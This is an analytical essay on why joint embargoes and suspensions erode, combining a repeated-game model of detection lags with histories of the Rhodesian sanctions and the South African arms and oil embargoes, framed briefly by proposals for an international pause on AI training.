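# How Multinational Embargoes and Suspensions Erode Over Time

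## Three ways a joint restriction wears down, and the basic incentive to cheat

Governments sometimes act together to stop an activity, such as nuclear weapons testing or the sale of oil to a country that has invaded its neighbour. Joint restrictions are an old tool of foreign policy and arms control, and they tend to weaken over time. Traders find ways around them, governments request and get exceptions, and occasionally a member withdraws. How quickly this happens matters to anyone who wants to set up a new restriction, including those who have proposed that states jointly pause the training of the most capable AI systems.

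An embargo is a joint refusal by a group of states, the senders, to trade some or all goods with another state, the target, without its consent. A suspension is an agreement among parties to stop an activity of their own for a time, as when nuclear powers agree to stop testing. The two weaken at different points, though people often discuss them together.

Under an embargo the target still wants the goods and will pay extra for them, so states outside the arrangement can profit by supplying them. A conduit state is a third state through which embargoed goods reach or leave the target. The political scientist Bryan Early gives an example in *Busted Sanctions*. In the spring of 2012 the European Union cut Iran off from SWIFT, the network that most banks use for international payments. Iran began to sell natural gas to Turkey for Turkish lira, which Iranians spent on gold, which international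 sanctions did not cover. Turkish gold exports to Iran reached $1.8 billion in July. When the press noticed, the traders switched to Dubai, and Turkish gold exports to the United Arab Emirates rose from $7 million in July to $1.9 billion in August. Couriers carried much of this gold in their hand luggage, each staying under the Emirati limit of fifty kilograms a visit. Early's theory is that close allies of the state imposing sanctions are among the best placed to profit in this way. Turkey is a NATO member, and the Emirates had been a military ally of the United States since 1994. A rarer type of helper acts from political motives and bears the expense itself, as the Soviet Union did with its aid to Cuba.

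Early considers such outside states a significant reason sanctions fail. His evidence comes from American sanctions, which other countries often had not joined, so there were more outsiders than there would be under a United Nations embargo. The mechanism still applies to joint restrictions in general.

The party that gains most from breaching a suspension is usually a member, which can resume the activity in secret and pull ahead while the others comply. Conduit states have no role in a suspension because no customer has been cut off for them to supply. Non-members affect it less directly, because continuing the activity themselves puts every member that holds back at a greater disadvantage.

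### Cheating, exemption and defection

Cheating means breaking a restriction in secret while claiming to observe it. In an oil embargo, for example, one sender's port authority might let tankers leave with papers naming a neutral harbour, knowing they will unload in the target, while the sender's ministers keep denouncing the target in public.

An exemption is an exception that the members write into the restriction at the start or grant later. In the same imaginary embargo, the senders allow diesel for hospitals. A year later they also allow it for water pumps, then for buses, and by the third winter much of the target's fuel arrives under valid permits, without anyone breaking a rule. The Turkish gold trade began in a similar way, because the sanctions did not cover gold. The United States later adopted measures against those who traded precious metals with Iran.

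Defection is open withdrawal from a restriction, or open refusal to apply it. For example, a new government in one of the sender states might announce that its companies will resume oil sales in January. Because defection is the easiest of the three channels to notice and date, it probably gets more attention in histories of embargoes than it deserves. Cheating and exemptions may have removed most of the restriction's effect long before any state openly defects.

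The three also reinforce one another. A member that suspects others of cheating has a better case for an exemption, and a member refused an exemption has a reason to leave.

### Four measures of erosion

The most direct measure of erosion is the leaked share, the part of the restricted trade or activity that continues despite the restriction. If a target imported 100,000 barrels of oil a day before an embargo and imports 30,000 now, the leaked share is 30 percent. The figure depends on the baseline. A target in recession would have bought less oil anyway, so the embargo may not have caused the whole drop.

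A second measure is the price premium the target pays. If the target pays $95 for a barrel that everyone else buys for $80, the premium is about 19 percent. Even when the leaked share is near 100 percent, a high premium can still hurt the target by acting like a tax. The premium also makes matters worse for the senders, because it is what a smuggler earns. This measure does not apply to a suspension, which has no target.

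Measuring the time to the first large breach requires deciding in advance what counts as large, such as a tenth of the trade before the restriction. It also requires the date of the breach, not the date the other parties discovered it. The gap between those dates is the detection lag, and much of the analysis below depends on it. Undiscovered breaches are missing from the record, so observed times to first breach tend to be too long.

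The time until a restriction formally ends is the easiest measure to look up and the least informative. According to Early, failed American sanctions last almost nine years on average, and some have lasted more than fifty. These figures measure how long governments kept a policy formally in place, but they are a poor guide to how long it restricted anything.

None of the four shows whether the restriction achieved its aim. An embargo that leaks 40 percent of the trade can still work if the premium the target pays drains its treasury and brings it to the negotiating table, while one that holds tightly for decades can change nothing. The United States has used sanctions since 1960 to try to bring down the Castro government in Cuba, which was still in place when Early wrote more than fifty years later. Early puts the overall success rate of economic sanctions at around 23 to 34 percent. Tight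 cooperation among senders does not obviously raise that rate. Drezner notes in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* that repeated statistical tests found either no link or a negative one between cooperation and success. This does not show that cooperation does harm, because senders may take the trouble to assemble a broad coalition mainly in the hard cases. But a study of erosion has to assess compliance separately from whether the restriction achieved its purpose.

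### The incentive to cheat

The prisoner's dilemma is the usual model of why a party would break an agreement it wanted. In this game, each of two players does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both cheat than if both cooperate. If the game is played only once, both players cheat. Repeated play leaves room for cooperation, because a player who cheats in one round can lose the other's cooperation in later rounds.

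A simple model has two parties to a suspension and divides time into periods of, say, a month. Each party receives C per period while both keep to the agreement. A party that cheats receives D per period until the other notices, which takes k periods (the detection lag). The agreement then collapses for good, and each party receives P per period. D is larger than C, and C is larger than P. Each party values the next period's payoff at d times this period's, where the discount factor d lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 for a patient party.

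A party that stays honest for ever can expect

C + dC + d²C + … = C / (1 − d).

A party that starts cheating now gets D for k periods and P from then on, which is worth

D(1 − dᵏ) / (1 − d) + dᵏP / (1 − d).

Honesty pays at least as well when the first amount is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − d) leaves

C ≥ D(1 − dᵏ) + dᵏP,

and moving the terms with dᵏ to one side gives

dᵏ(D − P) ≥ D − C, or dᵏ ≥ (D − C) / (D − P).

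The left side is the weight the party gives today to the first period after discovery. On the right, D − C is what cheating adds per period while it stays hidden, and D − P is the drop when it is discovered.

If C = 10, D = 15 and P = 5, the right side is 5/10, or 0.5. If discovery takes one period, the parties cooperate when d is at least 0.5. If it takes six periods with the same payoffs, d⁶ must be at least 0.5, so d must be at least about 0.89.

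| Detection lag, in months | Lowest monthly discount factor that sustains cooperation | Weight this implies for a payoff a year away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | under 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.50 |

Slow detection can therefore end cooperation on its own. Two parties with d = 0.8 can keep cooperating when detection takes three periods, since 0.8³ is 0.51. When it takes four, the figure falls to 0.41 and each party does better by cheating.

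The last column is less reassuring than it may look, because d reflects more than interest. On interest alone, any finance ministry values next year's money at far more than a quarter of this year's. But a leader who may lose office in the spring gives little weight to the summer, and so does one who expects the agreement to fall apart for some other reason. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of an industry where one drastic innovation could drive a rival out of the market. The more likely such an innovation is, the less each firm cares about later retaliation and the more tempting it is to cheat now.

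*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1998), derives a condition of the same form for agreements between states, in continuous time. Fearon notes that if states could detect and answer a breach instantly, there would be no short-term gain from it and so no enforcement problem. Unlike the symmetrical example, his model also shows that a lopsided agreement is harder to enforce, because the state with the worse terms has more reason to renege. If one party gets only 7 per period from the suspension where the other gets 10, the right side of its condition is 8/10. With a lag of six periods, it needs a discount factor of about 0.96, so whether the agreement holds depends on that party's patience. Exemptions can be understood as a way to lower this threshold. An exemption that raises the dissatisfied party's payoff back to 10 brings its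 threshold back down to 0.89, but the restriction then covers somewhat less.

The same formula shows why conduit states are so troublesome. A state that never cared about an embargo loses nothing when it collapses, so for that state P equals C. The right side of the condition then becomes 1, which no discount factor below 1 can satisfy, however patient the state is. Its payoffs have to change, for instance through secondary sanctions, which are penalties on third parties that trade with the target.

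A harsher punishment makes up for slow detection only to a degree. Ciarreta and Gutiérrez-Hita (2013), in *Collusion sustainability with optimal punishments and detection lags*, modeled firms that secretly agree to limit output and that answer a breach with one severe round of overproduction before returning to the agreement. For two firms, the discount factor required to sustain the agreement rises from 0.461 at a detection lag of one period to 0.773 at a lag of seven. At a lag of seven, five firms require 0.990, and for six firms no discount factor is high enough. I would not apply these figures to states, because they come from a particular model of quantity competition, but more members and slower detection should still compound each other.

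There is a hard limit at six firms because the punishment lasts only one round and cannot outweigh a long run of hidden gains. Longer punishments improve the prospects for cooperation. *Delayed perfect monitoring in repeated games* (2013) takes the classic result that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation and extends it to fixed, finite delays. *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) does something similar for delays of random length, using strategies in which players wait before they respond. All of this assumes that players can recognise a breach once they see it. Cartel theory has a separate set of models for noisy signals, where a bad month may be due to a rival's cheating or to chance.

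Fearon warns that the historical record overrepresents agreements in areas where monitoring looked feasible, because states have no reason to negotiate seriously over an agreement they expect to be unenforceable. Patience can also delay agreement. The more a state values the future, the longer it will hold out for better terms, because it will live with them for a long time. In Fearon's model, the expected delay grows without limit as discounting approaches zero.

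### When the parties know the end date

Now suppose the suspension runs for exactly twelve months instead of indefinitely. In month twelve there is no future cooperation left to lose, so both parties cheat. Both know this in month eleven, so they cheat then too, because complying would not secure cooperation in month twelve. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to each earlier month, back to the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry explains that when the number of rounds is known, cheating throughout is the only outcome that remains rational at every stage.

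A detection lag strengthens the incentive to cheat near the end, even for parties who don't reason that far ahead. In the model of *Cooperation Under Network-Constrained Communication* (2025), players meet for a fixed number of rounds, and an alarm about a breach takes some rounds to spread. If the alarm arrives after the last round, the breach goes unpunished. As the delay approaches the length of the game, cooperation becomes difficult or impossible. In a six-month suspension with a six-month detection lag, even a breach on the first day would be discovered too late to punish.

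The backward argument is fragile, however, and it breaks down in at least three situations that are common in international politics.

One way a suspension with a known end date can hold is if the parties will keep dealing with each other afterwards and could settle into more than one stable relationship. Suppose later relations can be normal, worth 8 to each party, or hostile, worth 2, and neither party can do better in either state by changing its behavior alone. The parties can then agree that a breach leads to hostility. Cheating in the final month gains 5 immediately (15 instead of 10) but loses 6 a month later, so it brings no net gain if d is at least 5/6, or about 0.83. The condition for earlier months is easier to meet. This works only if a breach is discovered before the parties choose their later relationship.

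Another is doubt about the other side's type. The argument needs each party to be certain that the other is coldly rational, certain that the other is certain, and so on. A small chance that the other party will honour the deal until someone breaks it can undo the argument. Suppose, with the payoffs above and no discounting, that this chance is one in ten and that the other party otherwise cheats immediately. A party that cheats now gets at most 15 and then 5 per period. A party that holds on gets 10 per period if the other honours the deal, and otherwise gets nothing for one period and then 5 per period. Holding on is better when more than 29 periods remain, so in a long suspension suspicion is dangerous mainly towards the end.

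The third is an unknown end date. If the suspension has some probability of continuing each month, that probability multiplies the discount factor and the original threshold applies again. For very patient parties with a one-month lag, a 50 percent monthly chance of continuing is enough to meet the threshold, which corresponds to an expected length of two months. With a six-month lag, the monthly chance must be about 89 percent, or an expected length of roughly nine months. An open-ended suspension can therefore be sturdier than a fixed one of the same average length, as long as the parties don't expect it to end soon.

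In practice, cooperation also doesn't unravel as the theory predicts. Sobel (1993), in *Backward-Induction Arguments*, defended the reasoning for ideally rational players but stressed that it implies little about ordinary ones. An older calculation by the economist Roy Radner suggests why. With the payoffs of 10, 15 and 5, a player who plans to cooperate until the second-to-last round, and stops earlier only if the other cheats, never ends up more than 10 points behind the best possible reply. However long the game, the most the player can lose is one round's worth of cooperation, which is serious over ten rounds but hardly matters over a hundred.

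*A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012), which sets out Radner's result, also reviews the earlier experiments. In games of ten rounds, most experienced subjects cooperated at first, began to cheat around the fifth round and rarely cooperated after the eighth. Friedman and Oprea then varied how quickly players could react. Pairs of students played for 60 seconds with a clock on the screen, so everyone knew when the game would end. When players could see and answer each other's moves almost instantly, median mutual cooperation was about 90 percent under most of the payoffs tested. When the minute was divided into eight blocks, and players saw each other's choices only at the end of each block, cooperation was less than half as common. With a single block, it practically disappeared. In further sessions with between two and sixty blocks, cooperation rose almost in a straight line as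 the blocks got shorter.

A block in that experiment acts as a detection lag, so the result supports the formula in a setting where backward induction should have ruled out any cooperation. But the subjects were undergraduates who earned about $17.50 each, and they could not hide a move for longer than a block, while governments can hide theirs for years.

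## Sanctions on Rhodesia, 1965–1979

Subsidiaries of Shell and BP in southern Africa supplied oil to Rhodesia, the British colony that is now Zimbabwe, despite an oil embargo that Britain had imposed and asked the rest of the world to join. The two companies kept this from the public for more than ten years. A British inquiry later traced the oil, so historians know more about how this embargo was evaded than they do about most others.

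### From a voluntary boycott to a ban on all trade

On 11 November 1965 Ian Smith's government, which represented the colony's small white minority, declared independence from Britain rather than accept a move towards majority rule. Britain had ruled out an invasion and turned to sanctions. Rhodesia looked like an easy target because it had no coast and no oil, and its exports came to about 40 percent of its national income, as Mlambo notes in *Honoured More in the Breach than in the Observance*.

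The United Nations Security Council called for a voluntary boycott within days, and Britain imposed its oil embargo on 17 December. On 10 January 1966 the prime minister, Harold Wilson, told a Commonwealth meeting that sanctions might well end the rebellion "within a matter of weeks rather than months", but it lasted fourteen years. His intelligence advisers had warned the previous October that even a full trade embargo would not by itself cripple the Rhodesian economy, according to Mobley's *The Beira Patrol* (2002), a naval history based on declassified British papers.

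The UN imposed binding sanctions in two steps. Resolution 232, in December 1966, covered Rhodesia's main exports and certain imports, including oil. Resolution 253, of 29 May 1968, extended the ban to nearly all trade. The British order implementing it also banned exports of television films, which, according to Africa Portal (2023), deprived Rhodesian children of the puppet pigs Pinky and Perky. By then few people expected much from sanctions. *Rhodesia* (1968), a South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA) paper written that May, described their failure as widely accepted and said that even the British minister responsible, George Thomson, had admitted it to Parliament.

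The slow start helped Rhodesia. Wilson had warned Smith of sanctions before the declaration, and Smith's officials used the time to set up front companies and trade offices abroad, some of which they called tourist bureaus. They also stored oil. When the embargo began, Rhodesia had enough for almost six months at reduced consumption, according to *Submission to British Government Inquiry on Allegations of Sanctions-Busting* (1977), compiled by two campaigning organisations, the Anti-Apartheid Movement and the Haslemere Group.

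### The Beira patrol

Rhodesia's crude oil had always come by sea to Beira, a port in the Portuguese colony of Mozambique, and then by pipeline to a refinery at Umtali. The embargo closed that route at once, and the refinery ran dry at the end of December. But in February 1966 a Rhodesian minister announced that a tanker was on its way, and in early March the Royal Navy began to patrol off Beira. On 5 April the *Joanna V*, a Greek-flagged tanker, sailed into the port. A British frigate escorted it but could not use force, because Greece had refused permission to divert the ship. Four days later, in Resolution 221, the Security Council authorised Britain to use force, but the resolution covered no other navy and no port except Beira.

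Britain had deliberately drafted the resolution narrowly, because a wider one might have led to a confrontation with South Africa. Enforcing a wider one would also have been beyond the navy's means. Officials calculated that blockading Mozambique's two main ports would tie up fifteen frigates, and that sealing every port in Mozambique and South Africa would take seven aircraft carriers and thirty escorts. So the frigates stayed off Beira while oil for Rhodesia came in through Lourenço Marques (now Maputo), further down the coast. In the patrol's first five years the navy intercepted 47 tankers bound for Beira and let 42 of them proceed. In all, 76 ships took part in the patrol, and one estimate put its cost at £100 million.

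Mobley's figures also show the patrol shrinking. Warships spent 717 days on station in 1970, 354 in 1972 and 161 in 1973. The patrol officially continued until 25 June 1975 because the Foreign Office thought ending it would look like giving up on sanctions.

The patrol did keep the pipeline shut. Even the Ministry of Defence, which wanted to end the patrol, accepted that Rhodesia had to spend more foreign currency to bring its oil in by rail.

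### The route of one barrel

In 1967, petrol could reach Salisbury, the Rhodesian capital, through a chain of sales. A refinery in Durban, on the South African coast, which Shell and BP owned jointly, made the petrol from Middle Eastern crude. A ship carried it to Lourenço Marques, where Shell Mozambique, which also belonged to the two companies, sold it to Freight Services, a South African forwarding firm. Freight Services sold it to GENTA, the Rhodesian government's purchasing agency. An unmarked rail tank car took it over the border, and GENTA sold it to the oil companies' subsidiaries inside Rhodesia, which sold it to motorists. Shell could therefore supply its own Rhodesian subsidiary without any Shell company outside Rhodesia recording a sale to a Rhodesian customer.

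Mobil's staff ran a similar arrangement, which they called a "paper-chase". In an internal document that the campaigners quote, one of them described its stages as "merely our false trail being laid".

Oil came by road from South Africa across Beit Bridge before the railway took over. In February 1966 a South African newspaper published a photograph of a tanker lorry with the P of BP's badge still visible through its grey paint. British diplomats kept watch from a car parked near the border gate. By the end of that month about 40,000 gallons a day were crossing, roughly half of what Rhodesia needed at reduced consumption. In September a British minister put the total by all routes at 220,000 gallons a day, when Rhodesia needed only 200,000 under rationing. The two estimates of Rhodesia's needs are far apart, but on these figures the first large breach came about ten weeks after the embargo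 began, and within nine months oil imports met all of Rhodesia's rationed demand.

The arrangement was legally vulnerable because Shell Mozambique was registered in London and therefore subject to British sanctions law. In January 1968 Shell and BP therefore began a swap with Total, the French oil company. Total took over supplying Rhodesia with as much oil as before, and Shell and BP gave Total the same amount in South Africa.

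The swap lapsed in 1971 and direct supply resumed. The foreign secretary, David Owen, told Parliament that the companies' London offices did not learn of this until 1974 and did not tell the government even then (Hansard, 1978). In 1976 South Africa's state oil company took over the Rhodesian trade. In return, the Shell and BP subsidiaries received a larger share of the South African market, based partly on their previous sales to Rhodesia. That arrangement was still in force when the inquiry completed its report.

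Mlambo puts Shell and BP's deliveries up to 1976 at about two million tons, or nearly 20 percent of Rhodesia's needs. That percentage looks too low, because Wilson later gave Rhodesia's consumption as 400,000 tons a year, which would make two million tons about half of ten years' consumption. The campaigners also estimated the two companies' share of the Rhodesian market at around half.

### What the British government knew

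According to Owen, ministers began to suspect British companies only towards the end of 1967. Until then they had mainly blamed the French. Thomson, the Commonwealth secretary, met the Shell and BP directors on 21 February 1968. Two weeks later the government told the House of Lords it was satisfied that the British oil companies "themselves" were not supplying Rhodesia. On 15 March Thomson's office wrote to Wilson that a good deal of Rhodesia's oil came from products that French, British and American companies had delivered to Lourenço Marques.

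Accounts differ on how much Thomson learned about the swap, and when. Mlambo, who relies on the inquiry's report, writes that Thomson accepted the arrangement at the February meeting and again at a second one on 6 February 1969. He also reports an allegation that Thomson called the government's position "quite defensible", since it could truthfully say that no British oil was reaching Rhodesia. Owen recalled in The Insider that the companies had fully disclosed the swap in 1968 and that the government took no steps to consider prosecution. Wilson, by contrast, said in his *1978 Speech on Rhodesia* that he had read the letter of March 1968 but took it to refer to unreliable dealers who resold British oil. The minutes of the 1969 meeting, which described the deal with Total, reached his office, but he said there was no record that he saw them.

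As late as September 1976 the government assured the UN sanctions committee that it had found no evidence of sanctions-breaking by any British company. The following March the campaigners published a report on Shell and BP, and within six weeks Owen announced an inquiry under the barrister Thomas Bingham. Bingham and Gray's *Report on the supply of petroleum and petroleum products to Rhodesia*, published in September 1978, confirmed that Shell and BP had supplied Rhodesia for most of the time since 1965.

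Shell Mozambique's direct sales began in December 1966. The British government learned of them about fourteen months later, if Mlambo is right about the first meeting, and everyone else nearly twelve years later. In the previous section's model, discovery brings punishment, but the British government had reasons to keep quiet. Serious enforcement would have meant an economic confrontation with South Africa, for which Britain had no partners, and sterling had just been devalued. Exposure would also have embarrassed a government that was complaining about other countries' breaches. Faster detection would have changed little, because the party best placed to detect the breach did not want to act on it.

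Owen argued that British companies could not have cut off Rhodesia's oil in any case. Rhodesia used only 8 percent as much oil as South Africa, which could have made up any shortfall, and Esso had offered in 1970 to supply the whole Rhodesian market at a discount. He was probably right about the oil, but the swap harmed the coalition. The Zambian president, Kenneth Kaunda, whose country had paid heavily to replace the oil it used to get from Rhodesia, said that Wilson had "lied to me just as he lied to the world".

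### False papers for chrome, asbestos and beef

Rhodesian exporters mostly relied on false certificates of origin. Time's *The Sanctions Busters*, which summarises an investigation by the London *Sunday Times* nine months after the first binding UN sanctions, explains how this worked for asbestos. The British company that mined most of it had set up a South African subsidiary in advance. The subsidiary gave each shipment South African papers, although the asbestos went from Rhodesia to a port in Mozambique and never entered South Africa. Other goods had certificates from Malawi or Mozambique. One Mozambican certificate covered corned beef, which Mozambique did not produce.

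Rhodesian chrome ore also travelled as South African, and much of it went to Japan. After one 20,000-ton cargo arrived, British diplomats made their 27th protest in six months and produced a chemical analysis of a sample stolen from the dockside. The Japanese government replied that the cargo's papers listed it as South African. The CIA's director later warned, in *Memorandum From Director of Central Intelligence Turner to President Carter*, that traders could blend Rhodesian chrome with South African ore, making it extremely difficult to detect.

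The *Sunday Times* found that Rhodesia was still selling as much asbestos and copper as before, almost half as much iron ore, and about a third as much chrome and tobacco. Sugar was the only export that sanctions had really stopped. Tobacco, the largest export, was hard to sell, though a representative of the Dutch tobacco trade boasted that his members could get all the Rhodesian leaf they wanted. According to SAIIA, 924 tobacco growers had given up their whole quotas by 1968 under a scheme that paid farmers to grow other crops, leaving 1,744 growers.

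Governments that had voted for sanctions also helped evade them. French companies shipped car kits and helicopters to Rhodesia, and France imported three times as much from the colony in early 1967 as it had a year before. An airline registered in Gabon flew Rhodesian beef to Europe and passed it off as Gabonese, although Gabon produced no beef. Gabon's president, Omar Bongo, had helped the airline, yet in 1977 he hosted a meeting of African ministers that condemned all collaboration with Rhodesia.

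South Africa and Portugal openly stayed out of the embargo and served as conduits for Rhodesian trade. Both had reasons to want the embargo to fail, and South Africa's leaders feared that its success would set a precedent for sanctions against apartheid. In 1968 the UN General Assembly called for measures to force both countries to comply. Britain and the United States voted against the resolution and blocked later attempts. The committee that monitored the sanctions could only name offenders.

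### The Byrd Amendment and the trade figures

The United States broke the embargo openly. Owen told Parliament that American companies had imported Rhodesian chrome for years despite the sanctions. In 1970 the mining company Union Carbide lobbied Washington for an exception, and in 1971 Congress passed the Byrd Amendment, which allowed Rhodesian imports until 1977, according to PolicyArchive. The amendment was an exemption under American law, but the Security Council had not granted it, so the other senders saw a defection by one of the Council's permanent members.

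Gwande's *Propping up the rebellion* (2025), which draws on British archives, reports that Rhodesia's exports fell from £142 million in 1965 to £80 million in 1966, the first year of sanctions. Exports were therefore still at 56 percent of their 1965 value. Sales within southern Africa fell only from £60 million to £50 million, while sales to the rest of the world fell from £82 million to £30 million. Zambia opposed Smith's government but still bought £20 million of Rhodesian goods because it depended on them.

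Rhodesia's exports had recovered in money terms by the early 1970s. Mlambo reports the UN committee's estimates for 1972 and 1973. *Huge holes in sanctions ring* (The Press, 1977) gives the 1974 figure, which the General Accounting Office, the audit office of the US Congress, took from UN records.

| Year | Estimated exports | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | £142 million (about $400 million) | Gwande |
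| 1966 | £80 million (about $225 million) | Gwande |
| 1972 | $474 million | Mlambo |
| 1973 | $640 million | Mlambo |
| 1974 | $600 million | The Press |

In 1973 the countries that admitted to importing from Rhodesia recorded only $171 million of its $640 million in exports, so nearly three quarters of the goods must have been declared as another country's. In 1974 nearly half of Rhodesia's exports reached world markets through South Africa, Botswana, Swaziland and Namibia. Auditors concluded that the United States had "not emphasised enforcement".

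The recovery in exports was weaker than it appears in current dollars, because American prices rose by more than half between 1965 and 1974. In 1974, $600 million bought roughly what $400 million had bought before the rebellion. If estimates from such different sources are comparable at all, Rhodesia's exports in 1974 were worth about the same in real terms as before the rebellion.

### Fewer routes after 1975

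Mozambique became independent on 25 June 1975, and its new government promised that no oil for Rhodesia would cross its territory. The last British frigate left Beira that day. On 3 March 1976 Mozambique closed the border. This might have been decisive a few years earlier, but Rhodesia had completed a direct rail link with South Africa in September 1974, and its oil now came that way. The United States repealed the Byrd Amendment in 1977, but in an analysis for President Carter, written in response to a directive of that March, the CIA judged that sanctions would not be effective as long as South Africa remained a conduit, and that South Africa was unlikely to stop.

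By 1978 Rhodesia depended on one neighbour for its oil and was fighting a war that had put roughly half the country under martial law. According to Hansard, a British minister told Parliament that without outside supplies Rhodesia's economy and its ability to fight would be "gravely impaired". In December 1979 Smith's opponents and the Rhodesian authorities signed a settlement in London that led to majority rule.

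### Did the sanctions matter?

Mlambo calls the sanctions largely a sham, and the evidence on compliance mostly supports him. He reports that 444 of the 593 companies accused of sanctions-breaking before the UN committee in 1978 were British, but a count of accusations does not measure how much each company traded. His claim that Rhodesia would have collapsed in weeks if every country had kept its promises is hard to believe, since South Africa and Portugal had promised nothing and Rhodesia began with almost six months of oil.

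According to Gwande, William Minter and Elizabeth Schmidt argued in a 1988 article that the sanctions worked and put real pressure on Rhodesia. The closed pipeline, the abandoned tobacco quotas and the stagnant value of exports suggest that evasion was expensive. Owen made a similar case in 1978, although he was defending his government's policy. He said sanctions had steadily weakened the economy, and that the wish to have them lifted had influenced Smith's government but not determined its actions.

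It is difficult to say how much sanctions contributed to the settlement, because the war grew just as the world economy went into recession and Mozambique closed its border. Mlambo writes that the economy thrived until 1974 and blames its later troubles mainly on the war, but one country's history is not enough to separate these effects. The war was also linked to the embargo. Owen believed that the failure of sanctions had encouraged Rhodesia's African nationalists to take up arms. On this evidence, the embargo mainly raised the cost of Rhodesian trade, which the government could afford in the early years but probably found much harder to bear once it also had to pay for a war.

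## Oil and arms embargoes on South Africa, 1963–1994

South Africa was the main conduit for Rhodesia's trade and, for three decades, was itself a target of embargoes. Governments that opposed apartheid, its system of white minority rule, tried to cut off its weapons and oil. The arms embargo became binding on all UN members in 1977, but the oil embargo never did because, as South African History Online notes, the Western powers blocked every economic measure in the Security Council. South Africa kept obtaining both weapons and oil, but it paid heavily for them.

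### Fourteen years to prepare

In August 1963 the Security Council called on all states to stop selling arms to South Africa. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm institute that tracks the arms trade, this was the first voluntary arms embargo the Council had agreed. The ODI, a London research institute, records that Britain and France abstained. The Council extended the embargo to equipment for making arms that December, and to spare parts, manufacturing licences and military training in 1970. The embargo became mandatory only with the Council's *Resolution 418* (1977), which all fifteen members supported on 4 November.

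Before Resolution 418 passed in 1977, South Africa bought designs along with weapons. The CIA's *South Africa* (1990), a partly declassified study of how the country evaded the embargo, dates the last big foreign sale to 1971. This $480 million package included assembling French Mirage fighters under licence, and the French completed it in 1977. Israel agreed to supply patrol boats in 1975, and Italy sold radars. When the resolution passed, South Africa's forces had what the CIA called a "10- to 15-year cushion" before their equipment became obsolete. On that estimate, the embargo, which lasted until 1994, could not have left them badly short before 1987.

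Manufacturing licences were more useful to South Africa than the weapons that came with them. Atlas, the state aircraft company, first built the French Atar jet engine under licence for the country's Mirages. Resolution 418 banned new licences, but Atlas's engineers kept what they had already learned, and by 1990 the company was making the engine on its own and had produced a lighter, more reliable version.

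### Armscor and its foreign partners

Atlas belonged to Armscor, the state arms company that the government set up in 1968 with R100 million, then about $140 million. By 1982 Armscor had assets of $1.2 billion, according to the CIA's *South Africa* (1983), an earlier study of the arms industry. Armscor's own workforce had doubled in ten years to 24,000, and another 80,000 people made weapons for its private contractors.

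Armscor did best with weapons for the army. In Angola in 1975, South African troops found that Soviet-made artillery outranged their own. In 1976, thirteen years after the voluntary arms embargo began and a year before it became mandatory, South Africa obtained the plans of a howitzer from Space Research Corporation, a Canadian company. By 1982 Armscor was producing the G-5, a gun that could fire about 40 kilometres.

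Aircraft and ships were harder to obtain. In 1989 the air force still flew six Canberra bombers, the same number as in 1975, and its Cheetah fighters were rebuilt Mirages rather than new aircraft. By 1990 the navy's two remaining frigates were in reserve. Resolution 418 had prevented the delivery of a corvette that France had built for the navy.

Armscor also depended on foreign help throughout. Signe Landgren's *Embargo Disimplemented* (1989) names France, West Germany, Israel, Italy, Britain and the United States as sources of its military technology. Four of those six had voted for Resolution 418. South Africa was the largest buyer of Israeli weapons from 1977 into the 1980s, according to Africa Is a Country's *Not exactly at arm's length* (2024). Between 1978 and 1986, a Durban shipyard built six patrol boats under an Israeli licence.

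Some of the trade was smuggling. Between 1978 and 1980, a Danish shipping firm arranged 19 illegal arms shipments from ports in western and eastern Europe. The papers included false end-user certificates, which name the supposed final buyer of the weapons. A Danish court convicted those involved, but the details reached the press only in 1983.

An Armscor official said in 1987 that South Africa could get any military technology it needed, though usually at a premium and in US dollars. Making weapons at home was also expensive because development costs were spread over very few units. The army needed only about 250 tanks, for example. Atlas began work on an attack helicopter in 1981. When it unveiled the aircraft in January 1990, an air force chief said it would be tested but not produced, because the government was cutting military spending.

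The CIA also expected problems for other embargoes. South Africa had built its arms industry outside international controls, so it had no reason to respect them and might sell weapons or technology to Iran, Chile or Taiwan.

### Oil from Iran, and then from middlemen

South Africa had coal but no oil of its own. African governments called for an oil boycott in 1960 and the UN General Assembly did so in 1963, but the Gulf producers kept selling. The first serious attempt came in November 1973, when the Arab League declared a complete embargo after the Arab-Israeli war. *Shell and BP in South Africa* (Bailey, 1978), a campaign pamphlet, reports that most Arab oil then stopped. Iran, a non-Arab country then ruled by the Shah, immediately increased its sales and soon supplied nearly all the oil South Africa imported.

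Much of this oil came through a consortium in which BP held 40 percent and Shell 14 percent. BP's chairman said in 1974 that the oil companies had "intentionally set out to thwart Arab attempts" at such embargoes. The British government held 68 percent of BP's shares when Bailey wrote.

In 1979 revolutionaries overthrew the Shah, and Iran's new government joined the embargo, which affected South Africa more than six years of Arab policy had. South Africa turned to traders willing to supply it in secret. Desai's *The Present in the Past* describes how the Strategic Fuel Fund, a state body run by officials of the fuel company Sasol, dealt with firms such as Transworld in Rotterdam and Marimpex in Hamburg. Some traders bought oil from producing countries and gave a false destination, while others bought cargoes already at sea. Producers usually asked for a certificate showing where a tanker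 had unloaded, but traders forged it or never sent it. Employees of the fund also bought oil that storage depots in the Middle East had written off as spillage or evaporation.

The tankers unloaded at a mooring about 2.5 kilometres off the coast near Durban, and a pipeline carried the oil ashore. Crews covered their ships' names with tarpaulin, and port staff used a code in all paperwork. In August 1989, ten years into Iran's official boycott of South Africa, a tanker called the *Fortuneship* arrived from Iran and unloaded under the name *Celina*. It returned ten days later as *Jaguar*.

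Secrecy also exposed the buyer to fraud. In December 1979 the tanker *Salem*, carrying 196,000 tons of Kuwaiti crude, unloaded most of it at Durban under the name *Lema*. Sasol paid $43 million for the oil, which was stolen from Shell. Shell had bought the cargo while the ship was at sea and expected it in Europe. The crew pumped in water so that the tanker would look full, and in January they sank it off Senegal.

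### Counting tankers from Amsterdam

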